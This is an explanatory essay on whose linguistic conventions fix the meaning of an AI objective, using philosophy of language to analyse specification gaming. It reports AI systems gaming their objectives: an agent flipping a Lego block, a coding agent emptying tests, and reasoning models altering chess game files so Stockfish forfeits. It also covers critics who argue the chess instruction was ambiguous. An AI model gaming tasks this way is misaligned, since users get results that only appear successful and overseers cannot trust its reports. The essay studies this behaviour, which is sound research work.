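# Whose linguistic community fixes the public meaning of an AI objective

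## What is the public meaning of an AI objective?

The public meaning of an AI objective is what the objective means by the shared conventions of some community, regardless of what its author intended. An objective, or task specification, defines success for an AI system. The notion is useful mainly for judging specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective but misses the point. Anyone who says a system missed the point has to say what the point was and what determines it. It could be determined by the designer's intention or by the conventions of language, but the second answer also requires saying whose conventions count.

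### The forms an objective takes

Words play a different part in each kind of objective. An instruction is a sentence or paragraph of ordinary language, such as a user's request that a chatbot shorten a letter. A reward function is a formula or code that assigns a number to what the system does. In reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error, training adjusts the agent to raise this number. Developers can also train a second model to supply the reward from human judgments of the agent's behaviour, so nobody writes the objective down in full. A test suite is a set of small programs that run software and check its output, and a coding system succeeds when its code passes every check. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing systems, with rules that define what counts as a solved task and sometimes what help the system may use.

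*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, uses "task specification" still more broadly, to include the choice of training environment. On that usage, a faulty simulator is part of the objective. The post describes a simulated robot whose designer hoped it would learn to walk, but which exploited a bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. A physics simulator has no public meaning that one could look up. But somebody has nearly always described the task in words, in an instruction, a manual or a research paper, and the conventions of language can be applied to that description.

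### Specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many writers on language models call it reward hacking. Their main example comes from a 2017 experiment in robot learning. The designers wanted an agent to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the agent was not touching the block. Stacking the red block on the blue one would lift that face well off the table, so the reward seemed to track the task. The agent found it easier to flip the red block over, which put the bottom face on top, high enough to earn the reward.

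According to the post, a fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Such criteria are easy to miss, and a more capable learning algorithm is more likely to find the gap left by a missing one.

In this account, whether the flip is a fault depends on the person's goal. A researcher who trains agents on Atari games to compare learning algorithms wants to know how well an algorithm achieves the objective it was given. For her, an unforeseen loophole is evidence of a strong algorithm, and Krakovna and colleagues call gaming "a good sign" from this point of view. But the flip is a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked.

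Surprise doesn't separate the bad cases from the good ones either. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, surprised experts with its Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, and the post treats that move as a welcome novelty because the designers wanted the program to win. The post places the block-flip and Move 37 on one spectrum and says "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". This is an odd concession if the definition works as it stands, because the definition depends on the intended outcome, and the cases would be easy to sort if the intention were always clear.

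### The designer's intention as a standard

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes misspecification as a gap between the ideal specification, which the designer intended, and the design specification, which the designer implemented. Anyone with access to the code can inspect the design specification, but the ideal specification, if it exists at all, is in somebody's head.

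An AI objective may be vague. A designer who wanted a red block on a blue one probably had no view about how far off-centre the red block could sit and still count. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a general difficulty, since it is hard to define and measure precisely what a person wants, which can lead an AI to game its objective.

An AI objective may also reflect the intentions of several people who disagree, such as the engineer who writes the reward function, the manager who commissions the system and the customer who types the instruction. The paper considers whether an AI system should serve the wants of an individual, a group, a company, a country or all of humanity. Even for a single person, it lists several things "what she wants" could mean, including her instructions, the preferences her choices reveal, the preferences she would have if she were better informed, and her well-being.

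Often, though, the designer has no intention about the case. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the false assumptions behind a bad specification are usually "details that simply never occurred to the designer". A designer who never thought of flipping the block had no intention about flipping it. She can say afterwards that she would have ruled it out, and in the Lego case everybody will believe her. In a less obvious case, she is making a new decision after seeing the result, and no person or machine could have used that decision to work out the objective beforehand.

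### What a speaker says and what she implies

It does not follow that a system should go by the bare words. The philosopher H. P. Grice separated what a speaker says from what she implies by saying it, and coined the word "implicature" for the latter. The encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature* gives the example of someone who reports that a couple fell in love and got married, which suggests that the love came first. On Grice's view, the report may still be true if they fell in love after marrying, because "and" contributes only its logical meaning to what the speaker said, and the order of events is only implied.

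According to Grice, hearers pick up such implications because they presume that speakers follow the Cooperative Principle, roughly the principle that each contribution to a conversation should suit the purpose the participants accept for it. People rely on the same presumption when they give instructions. A programmer who types "make the failing tests pass" implies, without saying so, that the tests themselves must stay as they are, because the accepted purpose of such a request is working software. A coding agent that removes the content of the tests has arguably done what she said, but it has plainly gone against what she implied.

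What a speaker implies is not private in the way an unspoken wish is, because to get it across she has to rely on expectations that her hearers share. Grice explained a speaker's meaning by her intentions. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a speaker means something when she intends her audience to believe it by recognising that very intention. But she can hardly expect an audience to recognise a wish she has given no sign of.

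This suggests a different standard for judging whether a behaviour is specification gaming. The judge asks what a competent member of the community would take the objective to require, given its words and how people usually understand requests of that kind. The designer's own account is evidence about this but no longer settles it. The standard works well for the Lego task. No ordinary speaker of English would say that an agent had put the red block on the blue one when it had turned the red block over beside the blue one, and one can know that without interviewing the designer.

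In this example, we judge that the agent gamed its reward by comparing the reward formula with an English description of the task. The formula also has its own public meaning among people who read formulas, and the agent succeeded by that meaning. This way of judging is limited when a designer supplies code and no description, because a judge then has much less to go on, perhaps only the variable names and the habits of people who write such code.

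### Meaning in a population

Nobody met to agree on the meaning of "stack", though the word "convention" suggests an agreement. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea that a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" once met to decide what to call a cow. The philosopher David Lewis answered this difficulty with an account of conventions that needs no agreement, which he first gave in his book *Convention* (1969).

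For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem. North Americans, for example, drive on the right. Each driver keeps right and expects the others to, and that expectation gives her a reason to do the same. Everyone would rather all drivers conform than nearly all. The choice is arbitrary, since driving on the left would have worked equally well, and all of this is common knowledge among the drivers. Together, these conditions are enough to sustain the practice.

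In the same account, a language is a function *L* that pairs each sentence *s* with a meaning *L*(*s*), the set of possible worlds in which *s* is true. There are infinitely many such languages, and most have no speakers. Lewis proposed that a population uses a language when its members keep up a convention of truthfulness and trust in it because they have an interest in communicating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions*, a speaker is truthful in *L* if she says only sentences whose meanings in *L* she believes, and a hearer is trusting in *L* if he gives other people's sentences their meanings in *L* and believes what he is told. Lewis regarded this as a description of a perfect case, and other philosophers dispute whether convention can fix meaning at all.

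His simplest example is the signal that sent Paul Revere on his ride. No lantern in the belfry meant that the British troops were staying at home, one meant they were coming by land, and two meant they were coming by sea. The lanterns had those meanings for the sexton who hung them and for Revere, who was watching for them, but not for a traveller who knew nothing of the arrangement.

On this view, a sentence has a meaning only relative to a population. *Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks 2008), a set of lecture notes, makes this explicit by restating Lewis's theory as a definition of "x means p in a population G". Here x is a sentence, p is a meaning and G is a group of people, and a claim about what x means can't be true or false until someone specifies G.

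An objective is more like a command than a statement, so truth does not quite apply to it. The natural counterpart to Lewis's pairing is a rule, or reading, that sorts behaviours into those that fulfil the objective and those that do not. Two populations that use the same words by different conventions can have different readings of the same text, so a behaviour that fulfils the objective on one reading may not fulfil it on the other.

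### Which population?

A linguistic community is a group whose members use and understand words by the same conventions. Four groups are obvious candidates for the community that fixes the public meaning of an AI objective. Engineers design the system, write its reward functions and tests, and have working habits for interpreting them. Domain experts, such as physicians for a medical system or accountants for a bookkeeping one, use the terms of their subject in settled ways. Lay users type many of the instructions and are affected by the results. The wider culture is the general public that speaks the language, including people who will never use the system.

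Suppose a hospital asks a system to report every "significant" difference between two treatments. A statistician will expect every difference that passes a statistical test, however small, while a patient will expect only those big enough to matter. A long list of tiny but statistically reliable differences would satisfy the statistician, but the patient would struggle to find the differences that matter in it. Outside work, the statistician also uses "significant" as the patient does. Because one person can belong to several linguistic communities, knowing who wrote the objective does not settle which community's conventions she was using.

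An objective's governing community is the community whose conventions settle what the objective means. Choosing that community is different from deciding whose interests the system should serve, which is the question Kenton and colleagues raised. For example, a hospital may run a system entirely for patients' benefit and still write the system's objectives in physicians' language.

### Observer-relative facts

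If a verdict of gaming depends on a choice among communities, it may seem to be up to whoever gives it. A distinction drawn by the philosopher John Searle helps state this worry. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) calls a feature of the world observer-relative if it depends on us for its existence, and observer-independent if it does not. His rough test is whether the thing could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. Gravity could have, but a twenty-dollar bill could not, since paper and ink are money only because people treat them as money. Still, anyone who thinks the bill is not worth twenty dollars is mistaken. Although the fact exists only because of human attitudes, its truth does not depend on the attitude of any one person who looks into it.

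In this wide sense, every fact about what an objective means is observer-relative, as is every fact about language. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) counts makers, designers, owners, buyers and sellers among the observers whose attitudes make an object a screwdriver. The worry about gaming requires a narrower sense, in which a verdict is observer-relative if it depends on the attitudes or choices of the person judging.

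A verdict is community-relative if it is true or false only once someone names a community, but is then the same for every judge. For example, "Two lanterns mean that they are coming by sea" is true for the sexton and Revere, and a historian who has never hung a lantern can still be right or wrong about it. But if each judge may name whichever community she likes, the verdict will vary with the judge after all.

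## Whose usage fixes meaning, according to philosophers of language?

Philosophers of language disagree about whose usage fixes the meaning of a word. David Lewis holds that the population sharing a convention does. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge give experts a special role within the community, and Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, appeals to agreement among its members. Donald Davidson and Noam Chomsky doubt that shared languages explain much. Most of these philosophers' examples are ordinary words such as "gold" and "arthritis", but people also use such words when they give objectives to AI systems.

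### Lewis and the boundary of a population

On Lewis's account, a population uses a language when its members keep up a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. Jackman (1999), in *Convention and Language*, lists the six conditions Lewis set for this, which are essentially the ones that driving on the right meets. An office whose staff use "biweekly" to mean every two weeks also meets them. The staff have seen colleagues turn up to biweekly meetings every other Monday, and they expect this to continue. Anyone who wants company at a meeting so has a reason to use the word the same way, and nobody wants a colleague to be the exception. They could have used the word to mean "twice a week" instead, and all of this is common knowledge among them.

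Now suppose the members of a nearby gym do use "biweekly" to mean twice a week, and two people belong to both groups. One of them writes to the other, "Let's meet biweekly." Lewis's conditions let us work out what the sentence means in the office and what it means in the gym, but not which of the two populations this message belongs to. Lewis took the population as given and asked what relation it must have to a language to count as using it, so his answer doesn't tell us how to choose a population.

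The conditions themselves might determine the population, which would then be whoever shares the convention. Lewis suggested that anyone who seemed to be an exception to the common-knowledge condition "might better be excluded" from the population. But the office and the gym both qualify as populations, and so does any pair of friends with a private joke. This approach might also make it impossible to misuse a word, because we could always treat a person who seemed to misuse it as an outsider.

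A defender of Lewis could say that the relevant population is the one whose convention the writer and reader are relying on. If the message is about a work project, that is probably the people in their office. This answer is sensible, but it relies on what two people expect of each other instead of a fact about a large group.

Critics have also found Lewis's conditions for a convention too demanding. Speaks describes a 1975 objection in which Burge imagines people who have never met speakers of another language and who believe that God gave them their own. They don't know that any alternative exists, so they fail the common-knowledge condition, but their words still have meanings. Jackman adds a real case from the linguist Dan Everett, who worked with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who reportedly believe that they could never speak any language but their own. Jackman proposes counting a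 practice as a convention if it could survive on Lewis's terms once people realised that it was arbitrary, even if they have not realised it yet.

### Putnam on elms and gold

Hilary Putnam argued in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that speakers, unlike those in Lewis's account, often don't know what their words apply to. He attacked a pair of assumptions that philosophers had usually held together: that knowing a word's meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that the meaning determines the word's extension, the set of things it is true of. If both were correct, two people in the same psychological state would have to be talking about the same things.

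Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. His concept of both was roughly that of a common deciduous tree, yet he referred to elms when he said "elm" and to beeches when he said "beech". To show that nothing in his mind made the difference, he imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, where people use the two words the other way round. Putnam's molecule-for-molecule duplicate there is in the same psychological state as Putnam, but refers to beeches when he says "elm".

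Putnam explained the difference by what he called the "division of linguistic labor". Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and some can test whether a ring is really gold. The wearer wants real gold but doesn't need to know the test, because she can rely on someone who does. This reliance is a form of deference, a speaker's readiness to let others settle what her words apply to. Putnam hypothesized that every linguistic community has some words that work this way. He compared them to a steamship, which takes a crew to run, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

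Putnam's experts are members of the same linguistic community as the people who rely on them. A jeweller and a customer share the word "gold", though the jeweller knows more about how to apply it. The customer doesn't speak a separate lay language in which "gold" means anything yellow and shiny.

This authority has limits. Putnam gave "chair" as an example of a word with no division of labour, since ordinary speakers can recognise one without help. Even for a word like "water", experts discover what it applies to rather than simply deciding. In 1750, nobody could have told water from a Twin Earth liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemical formula. Putnam held that "water" on Earth already applied only to H2O, because a liquid had to be the same kind of stuff as the samples people called water. Chemists later found out what that stuff was, and further research could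 have shown them to be mistaken. A term such as "tidy code" names no hidden substance to investigate, so an expert judging what it applies to has less to go on than a chemist, perhaps only her profession's habits.

Having several kinds of expert creates a problem. A 14-carat gold ring is about 58 per cent gold. A jeweller will call it gold, while a chemist may insist that it is an alloy. Putnam could reply that someone buying a ring defers to jewellers, and someone ordering laboratory supplies defers to chemists. That seems right, but it makes the choice of expert depend on whom the speaker is prepared to defer to, and she may never have thought about it.

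### Burge's patient

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the argument from words to thoughts. He used a thought experiment in three steps.

In the first, a patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He believes, correctly, that he has had it for years and that it is worse in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

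The second step changes only the society around him. The patient has the same body, the same pains and the same history up to the moment he speaks to the doctor, including the words he has heard and said. But in this society, physicians, lexicographers and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

In the third step, Burge interprets the imagined case. There, "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the patient has no other word for it. When he says "I have arthritis in the thigh", he does not express the false belief he expresses in the actual case. He probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all. Since everything about him considered in isolation is the same in both cases, the difference in what he thinks must come from his social environment. Philosophers call this view social externalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of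 Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines it as the position that the contents of our attitudes depend essentially on the norms of our social environments.

If Burge is right, a designer's intention and public meaning are less distinct than they seem. A designer who wants a system to detect arthritis intends it to detect what her community calls arthritis, even if she is mistaken about what that includes. Her community's conventions help fix what she intends, so appealing to her intention doesn't avoid them.

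In Burge's story, the standard for using the word belongs to the community rather than to doctors alone, and the doctor is someone who knows it well. Burge points out that the patient could have discovered the mistake by checking any dictionary, and in the imagined society, people other than physicians also use the word more widely.

One can object that the patient was never wrong about arthritis. He may have had a true belief about a wider class of ailments, which Jackman labels "tharthritis", and been mistaken only about which English word to use for it. The patient's reaction counts against this. If he had meant something wider, he could have told the doctor so and kept his belief, but he gave it up. This reply works only for patients who accept correction, not for one who says "I use the word for my thigh as well". In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey accepts neither the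 claim that the thought experiment shows that all belief contents depend on the community nor the claim that it extends Putnam's result to every general term.

So both arguments favour experts only where there is recognised expertise and speakers defer to it. Physicians have no special authority over "comfortable", nor software engineers over "polite", because hardly anyone would accept their correction on such words. Experiments can measure how readily people defer.

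### Can people who defer share a convention?

Jackman argues that speakers who defer do not satisfy Lewis's conditions. Lewis assumed that each speaker knows for herself when a sentence is true and tries to speak accordingly. But everything Putnam was likely to say about elms would be true both in English and in a language that swapped the meanings of "elm" and "beech", so nothing in his behaviour shows that he was being truthful in English in particular. Burge's patient is a harder case, because his usage fits a language in which "arthritis" also covers ailments in the thigh, and he expects other people to speak that language too.

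Lewis's defenders could say that trying to be truthful includes asking an expert when in doubt. Jackman replies that this may work for Putnam, who knew he couldn't tell the trees apart, but not for the patient, who had no doubt. It doesn't help with "water" in 1750 either, since there was no expert to ask.

Lewis suggested that proper names work a little like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on the circumstances of use. What a name refers to would depend partly on how the speaker had acquired it. Jackman objects to extending this to the rest of the vocabulary. An economist and a metallurgist who shared few beliefs about uranium would then speak different languages with respect to that word, and there would be no shared language for a convention to explain.

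Jackman points out that Putnam could intend to apply "elm" to elms only because he already spoke English. Appealing to this intention would be simpler, and Jackman agrees that it picks out the right language. But Lewis wanted to explain what it is for a population to speak a language, so he can't start by assuming that it speaks one.

Jackman thinks that we share a language in the way people share a project, by working on it together, so that what one person does affects what the others are working on. This differs from sharing a haircut, which two people can do by having similar hair, even if they have never met. Because we look to one another to find out how words are correctly applied, we can speak the same language without speaking in the same way.

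This suggests a way to draw the boundary that Lewis left open. A linguistic community would extend as far as people accept correction from one another. A physician and a programmer who use "record" differently would belong to one community if each would accept the other's correction, and to two if neither would. The drawback is that the boundary may shift from word to word. The programmer may defer to the physician about "arthritis" while the physician defers to the programmer about "database".

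### Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules

A community's past usage is finite, which is a difficulty for any theory that derives meaning from usage. Speaks reports an objection that John Hawthorne raised against Lewis in 1990. Most English sentences are too long for anyone to say, so two languages could agree on every sentence that people use and differ on all the others. People's habits would then fit both languages equally well. Lewis replied in 1992 that we can extrapolate from the part of the language that people use.

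Kripke had already given a reason to doubt that the right extrapolation is obvious. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he drew a sceptical argument from Wittgenstein's later writings. Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which he calls quus:

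- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both functions. If she meant quus in the past, she should now answer 5 to be consistent. The sceptic challenges us to find a fact about her that shows she meant plus.

Her past answers can't show that she meant plus. Appealing to a rule, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, doesn't help, because the sceptic can raise the same doubt about what she meant by "count". She may have been disposed to answer 125 all along, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add. A disposition also shows only what she would say, while the meaning of "plus" is supposed to settle what she *should* say. An image or a feeling can't settle that either, since neither contains instructions for every possible sum. The sceptic concludes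 that nothing about her, considered on her own, makes it true that she meant plus.

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts this conclusion and asks instead when other people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus". A teacher says this of a pupil whose answers agree with hers often enough and whose mistakes are not bizarre. If we consider a person in isolation, whatever seems right to him will be right, so the idea that he has gone wrong makes sense only when his answers can be compared with those of other people in a community.

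Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, describes when people treat one another as competent, without defining the right answer as whatever the community says it is. Kripke expressly rejected that interpretation. He said that a theory defining the correct sum as the answer nearly everyone would give would only repeat the appeal to dispositions, with a group in place of the individual. Such a theory would also imply that if everyone who added up a long column of figures made the same slip, nobody would have made a mistake, which is absurd.

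This reply avoids the absurd result, but it limits what agreement can do. A community can use agreement to correct one of its members, but agreement gives an outsider no ground for correcting the community, and the sceptic can still ask what all of its members together meant. Nor can agreement within each of two groups settle a disagreement between them. A lone pupil who insists on 5 no longer counts as someone who adds. If a whole town answered 5 with him, each group could only report that the other answered differently.

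### Davidson on malapropisms

In "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986), Davidson argued that people can understand each other without a shared convention. The title comes from Mrs Malaprop in Richard Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who boasts of "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Captain Absolute understands her, even though no English convention makes "epitaph" mean "epithet" and he had not learned her usage beforehand.

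The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* (2004) explains Davidson's terms for this case. The hearer's prior theory is how he is prepared to interpret the speaker before she speaks, and the speaker's prior theory is how she believes he is prepared to interpret her. Mrs Malaprop believes the Captain will take "epitaph" to mean epithet, but he is prepared to take it to mean epitaph. The hearer's passing theory is how he actually interprets the words on the occasion, and the speaker's passing theory is how she intends him to interpret them. The passing theories of Mrs Malaprop and the Captain agree, since both now assign "epitaph" the meaning epithet. On Davidson's view, successful communication requires only this agreement.

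Convention could explain this success only if speaker and hearer shared a systematic set of meanings before the conversation began. Their prior theories are systematic and exist in advance, but they differ, and their passing theories match only because the Captain used general intelligence to work one out on the spot. Davidson thought that nobody could reduce this ability to a system of rules. He saw the same ability at work in metaphors, unfinished sentences, unfamiliar names and slips of the tongue, and he concluded that there is no such thing as a language if languages are what many philosophers have supposed.

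The encyclopedia sketches a reply on Lewis's behalf. Mrs Malaprop is trying to say something true, and the Captain trusts that she is, since otherwise he would have no reason to repair her sentence. The convention of truthfulness and trust is therefore still in force, and Lewis could treat malapropisms as special cases that call for extra reasoning. Or he could say that the convention holds for the language of the passing theories. But that language may have only two speakers, who may use it for a single sentence, in which case the convention would no longer involve the large community that was supposed to make meaning public.

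### Chomsky on public languages

Chomsky's doubts about public languages come from linguistics. He distinguishes an I-language, a system represented in one person's brain, from an E-language, which is supposed to exist outside any individual mind, for example as a totality of utterances or as the shared property of a population. Linguists need I-languages to explain how children acquire speech, because acquisition is a series of changes in the child's brain. Chomsky thinks it adds little to say that the child is also learning a public object called English.

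According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of the case against such objects is that we can't describe them without laying down rules. Most dictionaries define "livid" as bluish or pale, but many speakers think it means red, because of the phrase "livid with rage". Anyone who says what the word means *in English* has to take sides, but a science of language should only describe what people do. Another objection is that the boundaries between languages can depend on politics rather than on how people speak. Serbo-Croatian stopped being one language almost overnight, when the politics changed but people's speech did not. Some dialects of the Netherlands are closer to dialects across the German border than to those of the Dutch coast, but we call them Dutch.

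Chomsky claims only that public languages have no explanatory role in the science of language. He does not deny that language is partly social, and he thinks his approach can accommodate deference. People who give instructions rely on how others will take their words, and they can do so even if linguists have no use for "English" as a scientific term. The point about boundaries is more troubling for anyone who hopes to find an already defined community whose usage governs meaning, since it suggests that similarities in speech alone will not identify one.

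If the strong version of Davidson's or Chomsky's view is right, no community fixes what a word means. On such a view, each person has an idiolect, a language of her own that we could describe without mentioning anyone else, and a conversation involves only a speaker and a hearer trying to understand each other.

### One instruction under each theory

None of these works discusses instructions to an AI agent, so applying them to one is an extrapolation. Suppose a manager tells an agent with access to personnel files, "Count the staff who had flu last winter." The agent counts every sick-leave form on which an employee wrote "flu". Many people use the word for any bad cold with a fever, and some for a stomach bug. Physicians reserve it for infection with the influenza virus.

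On Lewis's account, whether the agent followed the instruction depends on which population's conventions apply. If the office staff have a convention of calling feverish colds "flu", the agent followed the instruction as they use the word, but not as physicians use it. The manager may belong to one population that shares the staff's convention and another that shares the physicians', and Lewis's conditions do not determine which convention she was using.

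Putnam's theory favours the physicians' usage, since "flu" looks like a word with a division of linguistic labour. On that theory, the word applies to any infection with the virus, tested or not, so the agent's total is probably wrong. Burge's argument supports the same result even if the manager believes a heavy cold is a kind of flu, provided she would accept a doctor's correction. In that case, she asked for the number of flu cases and was mistaken about what counts as one. If she would instead reject the correction and say she only wanted to know who had been ill, neither argument gives the physicians authority over her instruction.

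The agreement that Kripke's Wittgenstein relies on would rule out some behaviour. Suppose the agent had always counted flu cases as the staff would have, but this year left out everyone who fell ill on a Sunday. Its earlier counts fit both the usual rule and the strange one, but neither the staff nor the physicians would say it was still counting flu cases. The two groups would disagree about the stomach bugs, though, and agreement within each group would not resolve the dispute.

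According to Chomsky, the word "flu" does not refer to anything by itself, and there is no public English in which to look up what it covers. The manager refers to something by using the word, and we can study her own linguistic knowledge and how she uses it.

On Davidson's view, assuming that an AI agent can interpret a speaker at all, it understands the manager's instruction if it takes it as she intended. If she was planning cover for sick leave and meant any feverish illness, and the agent took her that way, it understood her, whatever a physician would say. If she meant influenza and the agent took her to mean any illness that people call flu, it misunderstood her. To call that gaming, we would need further reason, such as evidence that the agent had understood her and counted the forms anyway.

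## How does a verdict of gaming change with the community?

Whether the agent that counted the sick-leave forms did as it was told depends on whose reading of "flu" applies. Verdicts of specification gaming depend on a community in the same way, and a more explicit definition of gaming can show where that dependence arises.

### A definition with two indices

If we take the 2020 definition by Krakovna and colleagues and put a public reading in place of the intended outcome, we get this version:

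- A behaviour *b* games an objective *S* relative to a community *C* when *b* fits the literal text of *S* but fails *C*'s reading of *S*.

*C*'s reading includes what the words imply but don't state, so a community can agree that a behaviour fits the words and still reject it. Programmers, for example, would reject what the coding agent did when it emptied the tests, even if they agreed that it fit the words.

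The first half of the definition seems to need no community, because "literal" suggests the words alone. But words have a literal meaning only by somebody's conventions. A strict physician may deny that the agent counted flu cases even literally. In her view it found no loophole in the instruction and simply got the count wrong. So the first half needs an index as well:

- *b* games *S* relative to *L* and *C* when *b* fits *S* by the literal conventions of community *L* but fails *C*'s reading of *S*.

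*L* and *C* are often the same people. They differ most clearly when the objective is code. In the Lego task, *L* was the people who read reward formulas, and *C* was the English speakers who would read the task description.

If *L* stays fixed and *b* fits the text, replacing one community *C* with another changes the verdict exactly when one of them accepts *b* and the other does not. Changing *L* while keeping *C* fixed can't turn gaming into success, since *C* still rejects *b*, but it can turn gaming into ordinary failure. Developers care about the difference between gaming and failure because a system that fails may need more skill, while one that games its objective may have plenty of skill but a badly written objective.

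### A model told to win at chess

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published the study "Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models". Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers gave each model a command line and told it to beat the chess engine Stockfish. According to Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025), Stockfish plays much better than any human or any model in the study. The researchers could follow the models' reasoning through a scratchpad, a text box for working things out.

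TIME, which saw the results before publication, reported that the researchers tested seven models. OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 tried to win without playing normally, though nobody had suggested it. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers prompted them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a later paper that contrasts its own method with Palisade's, adds OpenAI's o3 to the models that acted unprompted. It reports that these models edited the game state or related files in "a substantial fraction of trials", while the older ones first needed a hint that normal play would not succeed. Altering the stored position could make Stockfish forfeit. Some models did something milder, and Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, reported that o1-preview was among those that used Stockfish itself for help.

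The instruction began "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*. It also included the command for submitting moves and an invitation to look around before starting a game. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote on its scratchpad that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and it acted on the more permissive of the two readings.

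Critics objected that the task was ambiguous because the instruction was to "win" rather than to "play". A person given that instruction, a command line and an invitation to look around might well think that the researchers did not want them to play chess badly. Others replied that specification gaming comes from ambiguous instructions, and that people do tell coding agents to keep going until failing tests pass. According to The Decoder, the researchers thought the word "powerful" was enough to trigger the behaviour in o1-preview.

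The two sides agree about what the models did but disagree about which community's reading of the instruction counts. People who call the behaviour gaming read the instruction as chess players would, while the critics read it as people who solve puzzles on computers would. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* describes the study as documenting what a model does when honesty and achieving a goal conflict. But on the critics' reading the two don't clearly conflict, since finding an unexpected way through a puzzle isn't dishonest.

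More experiments of the same kind would not settle the matter. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found exploits in reasoning models from all the frontier AI companies. It also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the behaviour, and that exploit rates rose with reasoning effort. In most of its test environments, at least one model had a low exploit rate, which the paper takes as a sign that the tests measure something real about the models. This is some evidence that the instructions did not force every model into an exploit, but it doesn't show that the models with low exploit rates read the instructions correctly.

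### Three behaviours under three readings

Suppose three communities receive the instruction to win against a powerful chess engine. Tournament players take it to mean that the model must win with its own legal moves. A casual user wants to see the engine beaten in a proper game and doesn't mind where the moves come from. Entrants in a security contest, who look for weaknesses in a computer system, take the chess game to be the security barrier they have to get past.

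The table scores three behaviours from 0 to 10 on each reading, with 5 as the pass mark. The scores are invented for illustration. The verdicts assume that *L* consists of people who say "win" whenever the program records a win.

| Behaviour | Tournament chess | Casual user | Security contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own play, ending in a loss | 4 (failure) | 2 (failure) | 0 (failure) |
| Moves taken from another engine, ending in a win | 1 (gaming) | 8 (success) | 3 (gaming) |
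| Altering the stored position so that the engine forfeits | 0 (gaming) | 1 (gaming) | 10 (success) |

Nobody will call the first behaviour gaming, because a model that lost did not win even in the literal sense. Tournament players score it highest of the three because losing honestly is better than cheating, but it still falls short of the objective.

Taking moves from another engine is the worst sort of cheating at a tournament, but it gives the casual user what she asked for. The verdict is less obvious in the security contest. The model did what the text says by winning the game, but it found no weakness in the system, which was the point of the exercise. The contestants therefore have a different reason from the tournament players to say that it gamed the task.

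The last row reverses the verdicts of the casual user and the contestants, and also shows why the literal half needs an index. A tournament player may insist that "win" *means* winning by legal moves. In that case, the model that altered the position didn't win in any sense, and with her community as *L*, the entry in the first column changes from gaming to failure.

The scores are disputable because some casual users would be annoyed to learn that the moves came from another engine. How casual users would react is a factual question, and researchers can measure how far people agree on such cases.

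### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Three hand-picked behaviours might exaggerate how often readings conflict, but a mathematical result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) suggests that conflict is almost unavoidable once a system has enough freedom in how it behaves.

Their setting is reinforcement learning. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. A reward function *R* gives a number for taking an action in a state, and the value *J*(π) is the total reward the policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions *R*₁ and *R*₂ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

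*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ is an improvement under the first reward function but makes things worse under the second. If no two policies in the set are related this way, the reward functions are unhackable. The definition is meant for cases where one function is the true reward and the other is an imperfect proxy used in training.

A pair of reward functions is unhackable if either one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, so switching policies can't raise or lower that value. A pair is also unhackable if the two functions are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order. The main theorem is that these are the only unhackable pairs when the set of policies contains an open set. A set is open, roughly, if for every policy in it, all sufficiently small adjustments to that policy's probabilities are also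 in it. The set of all policies contains an open set, so the theorem applies to it.

The reason is that value is linear. Let *F*(*s*, *a*) be the number of times a policy can expect to take action *a* in state *s*, with later times counting for less. Then

*J*(π) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) *F*(*s*, *a*),

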